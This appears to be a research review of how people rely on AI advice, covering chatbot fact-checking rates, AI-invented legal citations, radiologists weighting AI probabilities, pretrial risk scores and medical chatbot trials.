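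Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational, since relying on a system more accurate than oneself may be the best policy. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says the key is calibration, or knowing when an AI is helping people think and when it is thinking for them.

The break-even calculation supports this view, but it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose again that the AI is right 90% of the time. For every 100 puzzles, its right advice would add about 23 correct answers and its wrong advice would cause about 1.4 extra mistakes. People would be better off without the AI if each mistake it causes does more than 16 times the damage of each mistake it prevents. This is unlikely for puzzles, but an invented legal precedent can easily do that much more damage than a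 weak argument.

People mostly couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so they couldn't reliably avoid this damage. In the first experiment, their decisions to follow or reject advice separated right from wrong advice with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. So even a person who is right to trust an AI on average may need to check its answer when a mistake would be serious, especially if checking is quick.

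The AI in these experiments also made far more mistakes than current models do on most ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. But a more accurate aid doesn't necessarily make people better at catching its mistakes. The aid in Skitka's flight simulator was rarely wrong, yet students usually followed its wrong advice.

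### How often users question answers in real conversations

Records of real conversations show what people do when no researcher has planted a mistake. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot replies and the messages users sent next. The conversations came from one collection of chats people had shared publicly and another of chats people had agreed to give to researchers.

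A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation from the chatbot. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases. In the rest, they carried on without visibly questioning it.

Users questioned replies much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the replies. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than help with writing. This makes sense because it is easier to notice that a program doesn't run than that a paragraph is badly judged.

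Many replies appealed to an authority without giving users a link to check. About 32% of the replies that Biswas and Lin analysed appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The program that detected these appeals made many mistakes, and correcting for them reduces the 32% to about 21%. The saved records may also lack some links that users saw on screen.

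The 28.7% rate could be too low or too high, because Biswas and Lin did not measure whether the answers were right. Some people who carried on may have checked the answer in another window, and people who left after a reply don't appear in the data. People may also be more likely to share conversations in which something odd happened.

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is also a weak check, because the reply comes from the system that made the claim. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted mistakes in the chatbot's answers, such as false admission prices, and told it to defend them if anyone objected. They then looked for the mistakes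 in people's finished work and compared the results with a record of every click, scroll and keypress.

In the trip-planning task, people who let many mistakes through often pasted text five or six times in a minute, usually whole paragraphs, without editing it. People who let few through pasted less, sometimes revised what they had pasted, and were more likely to start by reading the task. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it before placing each item, while the more careful participants read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. A few people hesitated before asking the chatbot anything, but then accepted what it told them.

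A program could watch for such behaviour and warn the user, but these patterns are not yet reliable enough. Each appeared in only one or two of the three tasks, and some came from fewer than ten people. People who copy whole paragraphs also copy any mistakes in them, so the link between copying and mistakes doesn't show that they trusted the chatbot more. They may have been in a hurry, since they had only 15 minutes for each task.

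### Invented cases in court

Court records are one of the few places that show people acting on wrong AI answers with serious consequences. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, a judge in New York penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve lawyers.

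A senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. It reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to the Guardian, as quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation of the mistake "unsatisfactory". In Massachusetts, a federal judge removed a lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings. The lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

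Lawyers have little excuse for such mistakes. They know they can lose their reputation over an invented case, and they can look up a citation in a minute or two. Hicks describes a free tool for this. Lawyers who use specialist products still need to check citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

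An invented citation can reach court because lawyers failed to check a colleague's work, rather than because they trusted AI too much. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes a petition in Utah that cited a case invented by ChatGPT. An unlicensed law clerk had used the chatbot, and the lawyers, who said they didn't know this, filed the petition without reviewing it. That failure led to a $1,000 penalty.

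Many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer and know little law, so an AI that is often wrong may still improve their arguments. They may also not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or where to check that a case is real. In *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner), Charlotin says that AI has improved access to justice despite the invented citations these litigants file.

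In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because their arguments are otherwise sound. But the other side and the court have to spend time searching for cases that don't exist.

### What the count of court cases can't show

We can't calculate from the database how often people who use AI in court file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Eight hundred bad filings would be 0.8% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.008% of ten million. The number of AI-assisted filings is probably large, since Hicks cites surveys in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

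Charlotin generally includes a court case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so the count also leaves out mistakes that no court wrote about. These include invented cases that people removed before filing because they checked the AI's answer, and those that neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

Courts can't always tell whether a made-up citation came from an AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer denied using AI to write that part, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a database run by Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident.

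Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that roughly 6% of citations were defective every year, with no jump after generative AI became common. They warn in their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), that it is very hard to separate AI inventions from human errors at this scale. A few thousand invented cases could easily go unnoticed among so many ordinary errors, so the finding doesn't rule out harm from AI, but it suggests that invented cases are a small share of all faulty citations.

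The trend is uncertain too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing from year to year. But Charlotin's count of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful, but no bar survey tracks how carefully they check citations (Garner, *Bryan Garner on Words*).

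People may be no better at catching AI's mistakes even if the number of invented cases falls. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. The cases in such a brief are real, so looking up the citations would not reveal the mistakes.

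## How well do people combine an AI's probability with their own judgement?

Many AI systems for professionals give a probability to someone who has examined the same evidence. For example, a doctor who has read an X-ray may also see an AI's estimate of an 80% chance that it shows disease. The doctor then has to combine that figure with their own reading.

### How two opinions should combine

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 (80 divided by 20), and 50% is the same as odds of 1. If D means that the patient has the disease, R is the doctor's reading and A is the AI's output, then

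$$\frac{P(D\mid R,A)}{P(\bar D\mid R,A)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\bar D)}\times\frac{P(R\mid D)}{P(R\mid\bar D)}\times\frac{P(A\mid D,R)}{P(A\mid\bar D,R)}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The other two are likelihood ratios, which show how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the patient has the disease than if they don't. The last factor is conditional on the doctor's reading, so it measures only what the AI adds.

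Suppose half of such patients have the disease, so the odds start at 1. The doctor's reading alone gives a 70% probability of disease, a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and the AI's output alone gives 80%, a ratio of 4. If the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, the odds become 7/3 × 4 = 28/3, a probability of about 90%.

But the doctor and the AI looked at the same X-ray. If the AI's output already reflects everything the doctor saw, the doctor's reading adds no information and the right answer is the AI's 80%. A doctor who still arrives at 90% has counted the same evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

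Suppose the doctor makes this mistake and also gives the AI only half the weight it should have. Halving the weight in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, so 4 becomes 2. The odds are then 7/3 × 2 = 14/3, a probability of about 82%, so the two errors nearly cancel out.

They don't always cancel. In the second column of the table, only 10% of patients have the disease, but the doctor's reading implies a 50% probability of disease and the AI's output implies 30%.

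| | Doctor 70%, AI 80%, half of patients ill | Doctor 50%, AI 30%, a tenth of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer if the two are independent | 90% | 79% |
| Right answer if the AI used everything the doctor saw | 80% | 30% |
| Doctor assumes independence, gives the AI half weight | 82% | 66% |

An output of 30% is three times the usual rate of disease, so by itself it is evidence that the patient is ill. But if the AI's 30% already takes into account everything the doctor saw, the doctor should lower their own estimate from 50% to 30%. A doctor who overlooks this shared information raises it to 66% instead. Giving the AI less weight makes the error smaller, but the doctor still raises the estimate when they should lower it.

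### Radiologists with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for both errors among the 227 radiologists whose data Martin later reanalysed. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists always saw a patient's chest X-ray, but only sometimes saw an AI's predictions or the patient's history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied which of these they saw.

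The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used no other information about the patient. The radiologists first read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. They then gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered cloudy areas in the lungs and problems around the heart. Agarwal and colleagues judged the answers against the same five experts as Martin.

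The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' reached 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained useful information that the AI's lacked.

Giving radiologists the patient's history reduced their average error, the distance between their stated probability and the expert verdict, by 4%. Showing them the AI's predictions didn't significantly reduce it, even though this cut the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Their answers improved when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. Someone who understood the AI and combined the evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, after seeing an intermediate probability, because they could give it little weight.

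To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

$$\log O_{\text{final}}=b\,\log L_{\text{AI}}+d\,\log O_{\text{own}}$$

Here O_own is the odds from the radiologist's own reading, L_AI is the likelihood ratio of the AI's output, and O_final is the odds the radiologist states after seeing both. The radiologist updates correctly only if b and d both equal 1 and L_AI reflects only the information the AI adds to the radiologist's reading.

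For this part of the study, 68 radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI. Their answers without it gave O_own. To estimate how much information the AI added to the radiologist's own, the researchers trained a program to predict the expert verdict from both sets of probabilities. They fitted the equation with this corrected likelihood ratio and with a naive one that ignored the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's.

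The naive version fitted the radiologists' answers much better, which is the evidence for correlation neglect. In that version, the radiologists gave the AI a weight (b) of 0.26 and their own reading a weight (d) of 0.88. A doctor with these weights would answer 75% in the first example above, which is lower than either correct answer.

The researchers also used the two likelihood ratios to predict where the AI would help and where it would harm.

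| Naive update compared with the correct one | Share of readings | Actual change in average error with AI | Change if radiologists had combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero, so the AI had no effect on average. If people had combined the AI's probability with their own judgement correctly, the average error of about 0.22 would have fallen by roughly 0.08.

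### Why the researchers would separate people and AI

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should diagnose each patient: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and that the AI is free, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should handle nearly every patient. If a missed case costs a great deal, a radiologist should handle about half of the patients, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction but gives it too little weight. When it is unsure, its prediction tends to mislead the radiologist, so there are few patients for whom the two do best together. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own judgement,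 many more patients should go to both.

This conclusion depends on how people behaved with one AI, after brief training and without learning whether their answers were right. Agarwal and colleagues accept that training or experience might change the result. They also considered one abnormality at a time, whereas a real patient may have several. A radiologist who knew that the AI had referred only difficult cases might also read them differently.

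The estimates are also weaker because the researchers hadn't chosen the method for estimating the weights in advance, as they had specified the main experiment. Radiologists may have given the AI a low weight because they underestimated its accuracy, rather than because they are bad at combining probabilities. The researchers leave this possibility open. Only 16% of participants said they thought the AI was inaccurate, but those who considered it accurate could still have underestimated how accurate it was.

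The study measured accuracy against the judgement of five experts who saw each patient's history, so participants who also saw it may have agreed with the experts more partly for that reason. The results held under several other standards, including one limited to clear-cut cases, but all of these standards relied on radiologists' opinions.

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, had a firmer standard for judging accuracy, because biopsies had established whether each patient had prostate cancer. Eight radiologists diagnosed 75 patients from MRI scans, first alone and then after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI was right 69.3% of the time. The AI helped them, but they would probably have done better still by always following it. The three-point gap between the assisted radiologists and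 the AI could be due to chance, but in a second round it was larger and statistically significant.

Averages also hide differences between people. In the chest X-ray study, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI. Yu and others reanalysed the data in 2024 and, according to Agarwal and colleagues, found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin found that calibration was a better predictor, although that result was fragile.

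### Older research on evidence and advice

Long before radiologists used AI, psychologists had found that people revise their beliefs too little when they get new evidence. In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), Ward Edwards described a bag that is equally likely to hold 70% red and 30% blue poker chips or the reverse. Someone draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The odds become (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of about 97%, but most people estimate between 70% and 80%.

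People also give too little weight to advice. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, found that people moved only about 20% to 30% of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. They suggested that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's, so their own seems better supported.

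*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether distrust or confusion could explain why people discount information from others. Participants guessed the colours of balls in an urn and gave less weight to balls a teammate had drawn than to balls they had drawn themselves, even when they watched the teammate draw. They seemed to give more weight to evidence they had helped produce. A radiologist who has just spent two or three minutes examining an X-ray may likewise favour their own reading over an AI's probability.

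In an experiment by Enke and Zimmermann (2019), people received several reports that partly repeated the same information, and many of them counted it more than once. This mistake, called correlation neglect, makes people react too strongly when the reports agree, whereas conservatism makes them react too weakly. The radiologists showed both habits, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

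### Confident accusations of lying

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied how people respond when an AI judges that someone is lying. Their 373 participants read short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation and judged whether each account was true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true. The researchers told some participants that the AI was right 89% of the time and others that it was right 54% of the time.

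When the AI judged that someone had lied, participants' ratings on a 100-point scale were an average of 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's. When it judged that someone had told the truth, their ratings were only 5 points closer to "lie". Participants departed further from the AI's judgement that someone had lied when it was more confident. With the more accurate AI, participants distinguished lies from truths with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone, so departing from its judgements made them less accurate.

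The title overstates what the effect of confidence shows. A participant who always went 60% as far from the midpoint as the AI would agree with its verdicts, but would differ by 2 points from a verdict 5 points from the midpoint and by 18 points from one 45 points away. Some of the growing gap between people's answers and the AI's may therefore reflect caution about extreme answers. That caution can't explain why people were much more sceptical of accusations than of verdicts that someone was honest.

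The researchers had also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so its confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than its less confident ones. Participants didn't know this, but they lost nothing by ignoring the confidence and would have done best by following the accurate AI's side of the scale. The researchers also found that the effect of confidence on accusations depended on the AI's accuracy, but this result disappeared when they put back 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

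Loconte and colleagues suggest that people know a false accusation does harm and assume that others are honest. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies departed from its output more (correlation 0.34). People are usually little better than chance at this task, so such confidence is rarely justified.

### Judges who see a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. Many courts give judges a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. These scores are weaker predictors than the X-ray AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six such tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

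Judges often depart from the recommendations that come with the scores. In one large US city between 2016 and 2020, they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A judge may accept an algorithm's predicted risk but apply a different threshold for detention, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) therefore compared each judge in one city with a hypothetical rule that released the same share of defendants, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had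 released.

The judges did worse than the rule on average. Missed court dates and new arrests were 2.4 percentage points (15%) more common among the defendants they released. About 90% of judges did worse than the rule, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of the judges did better than the rule, apparently because they used relevant information that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they became up to about 12 percentage points less likely to release other defendants.

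A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced different results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that recommended either requiring a cash deposit or releasing the defendant without one.

Judges who saw the tool's recommendation agreed with it in about 75% of cases. Judges who didn't see it made the decision it recommended in 70% of cases, so seeing it changed few decisions. Nor did seeing it significantly improve decisions. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the tool, but that figure is for cases where judges didn't see the recommendation.)

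In Dane County, however, always following the tool would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge. In cases where the judge didn't see its advice, the tool recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge required it 25.2% of the time. Following the tool would have imposed bail on more people who weren't going to offend. This is compatible with the finding that most judges in the other city predicted risk badly, because a score can rank defendants well and still come with a recommendation that is too harsh. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an equally lenient rule, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its own stricter threshold.

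When scores change decisions, the change may not last. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that a new risk score in a large Texas county reduced detention before trial by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar decline in the effect of risk scores given to judges at sentencing in Virginia. The two conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most, and find no sign that judges rely on them too much.

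### Why discount a percentage but accept a chatbot's answer?

Radiologists gave an AI's probability about a quarter of the weight it deserved, while people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Part of this difference comes from how researchers measured reliance. Someone who gives AI as little weight as the radiologists did, and has no idea which of two answers is right, starts at 50%. If the AI gives one answer an 80% chance, this person moves only to 59%, but still chooses that answer. Researchers would find underweighting if they measured the change in probability, but complete acceptance if they counted choices.

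With the same weights, a radiologist whose own estimate is 20% would move only to 30% and keep their original diagnosis. People with little evidence of their own will therefore follow advice more often, even if they are just as conservative. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot users also became far too confident, and some abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own.

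Expertise may add to the effect if professionals overrate their own judgement. The correlation in the lie-detection experiment fits this, but the participants were lay people, and the experiment didn't manipulate their confidence. Lay people can also discount numerical advice heavily. In an experiment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who predicted whether defendants would reoffend changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. And professionals can accept too much advice, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did when the supposed AI suggested a wrong classification.

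People may respond differently to an explained answer than to a bare percentage because the percentage comes without reasons. Yaniv and Kleinberger's account of discounting predicts this, and Steyvers and colleagues showed that longer explanations raise people's confidence in an answer. None of the experiments described here gave people the same advice both as a percentage and as an explained answer, so they don't show how much of the contrast comes from the form. Research on bail decisions suggests that form can matter even without an explanation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges changed their decisions when they received recommendations as well as risk predictions, although the predictions stayed the same.

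Unlike people solving puzzles in an experiment, professionals also answer for their mistakes. Fear of blame could make them more or less likely to follow a recommendation, since following a bad one and overruling a good one can both be hard to defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, while defendants' rates of misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny thus made these judges discount the algorithm less, at least when it recommended the more cautious choice.

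Agarwal and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, that radiologists fear liability and so raise their probability estimates in response to the AI but never lower them. The data didn't support it. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI gave a very low probability that anything was wrong. Paying some of them for accuracy also made no significant difference, although a bonus is a poor way to simulate the threat of a lawsuit.

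Finally, a radiologist usually forms a view of the X-ray, whereas a chatbot user may ask before thinking about the question. The urn experiment supports the idea that people favour evidence they gathered themselves. But having already committed to a diagnosis doesn't seem to be the main problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's effect was much the same when they looked only at the first set of patients each radiologist read, whom the radiologist hadn't already diagnosed.

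Chen and colleagues changed the order in their second round, at least a month after the first, by showing the same eight radiologists the AI's diagnosis before they gave their own. The radiologists followed the AI more often than in the first round, but on the 50 patients who appeared in both rounds, their AUC was 0.708, compared with 0.711 when they had diagnosed the patients alone first. The AI's AUC was 0.763. The radiologists had also just seen how their accuracy compared with the AI's, so either the new order or this feedback could have made them follow it more.

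## Why can a model that does well alone fail to help its user?

The AI in the radiology experiments examined the same X-ray as the radiologist, but a chatbot has only what the user types. The person with the sore calf may not mention last week's long flight, because they don't know that long flights raise the risk of a blood clot. Even if the chatbot lists a clot among several possibilities, the person has to decide how seriously to take it.

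A medical exam question removes both difficulties, because it already includes the flight and the possible answers, and nobody has to act on the reply. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on such exams, but *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that these scores don't show that people who consult a model will get nearly perfect advice. This applies particularly to systems that would decide, with little or no involvement from a doctor, how urgently a patient needs care.

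### A trial with ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the conclusion directly. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache. For each scenario, the doctors agreed on the best of five options, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

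The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. One group could chat with GPT-4o, another with Llama 3 and a third with Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

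The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These people did clearly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%. The paper's abstract describes their result only as no better than the control group's.

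The models did much worse at choosing a course of action, getting it right 56.3% of the time on average when they had the full scenario. Their users chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

The models outperformed their users by about 60 percentage points at naming conditions but by only about 12 at deciding where to seek care, which matters more to a patient. Someone who always followed the models' choice of care would still have been wrong 44% of the time. Part of the larger gap came from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favored models that listed many possibilities over participants, who named 1.33 conditions on average.

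### What went wrong in the conversations

When the models had the full scenario, they mentioned a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time. Participants named a relevant condition in at most about 35% of their answers, so even when the model had mentioned one, they named one at most about half the time.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which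 limited how useful the model's replies could be.

The models also misinterpreted what people told them. In two conversations, a model focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

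In the most serious example, two people had the same scenario, bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of such a bleed. But the second person's symptoms could also have meant meningitis, so the model had enough information to send them to hospital too.

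Finally, participants had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than picking suggestions at random. Steyvers's participants also had trouble telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Which failures come from overestimating the model?

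People may leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters, rather than because they overestimate the chatbot. They probably wouldn't mention it to a doctor either, but doctors learn to ask. Overestimation could contribute if people assume that a chatbot would also ask about anything important, but Bean and colleagues didn't measure what participants expected.

A person who leaves a correct suggestion out of their answer makes the opposite mistake, underreliance. The participant whom the model told to lie down in the dark would have overrelied on it by doing so, although the model made the first mistake. Two participants gave better evidence of misplaced trust when they explained their choices as if the chatbot were a person. One of them said that it had seemed pretty confident.

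The chatbots didn't seem to make participants more confident in their own decisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3 users were about as confident as the control group, and Command R+ users were less confident. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, access to a chatbot raised confidence. GPT-4o users were nonetheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to family and friends for medical purposes, even though the model hadn't helped them choose better care.

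People overestimate a model most clearly when they treat its exam score as a forecast of how well its users will do. Bean and colleagues checked this with 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

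Simulated patients played by GPT-4o didn't reliably predict the real participants' results either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well in different scenarios from real people. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only this way would expect too much of it.

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Payne says that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The transcripts support this, but the trial doesn't show that it is more dangerous than searching the internet, because the control group chose the right care no more often than the people who used a language model.

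### Newer models and real patients

The trial took place in late 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too. The participants also had no real symptoms. Somebody in pain can answer questions that the scenarios don't cover and has a stronger reason to think about the reply, but may also be frightened.

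Google researchers have since studied people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, each randomly assigned to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

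For 517 people who reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other professional, clinicians checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included it. The versions that interviewed the user listed it in 72% to 78% of cases and were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version led by the user. The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations but couldn't ask their own questions.

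Real people can therefore give a model much of the information it needs if it asks them. But some participants already had their diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which may have helped them mention the right ones. The study also measured only whether the diagnosis was on the list, so the fair comparison is with the 69% of conversations in which Bean's models mentioned a relevant condition, not with the answers Bean's participants gave afterwards.

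Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested another Google system, AMIE, with 100 patients at a clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. Doctors watched every chat for safety problems and never had to stop one. AMIE's suggestions included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the doctors who saw the patients found its summaries useful. But these doctors could see AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, which may have influenced some of the diagnoses. Clinic staff had also excluded emergencies, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise one.

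Both studies found benefits, but neither compared the care people chose with and without a chatbot, and few studies do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care. These studies relied mainly on what people said about chatbots, and the evidence on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice came largely from what they said they would do.

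### Does it help if the chatbot asks questions?

People like chatbots that ask for missing information. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary version of Gemini and with one designed to ask for more context. They rated the second as more helpful and better tailored to them. But the researchers measured satisfaction rather than accuracy, and a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

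*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect people's willingness to check. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock, a flat or a car. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's plan, and the other half saw a plan immediately. Each person judged three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a participant who needed a lock installed within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. The plan would then recommend a lock they could install themselves, but one that took two weeks to arrive.

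| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

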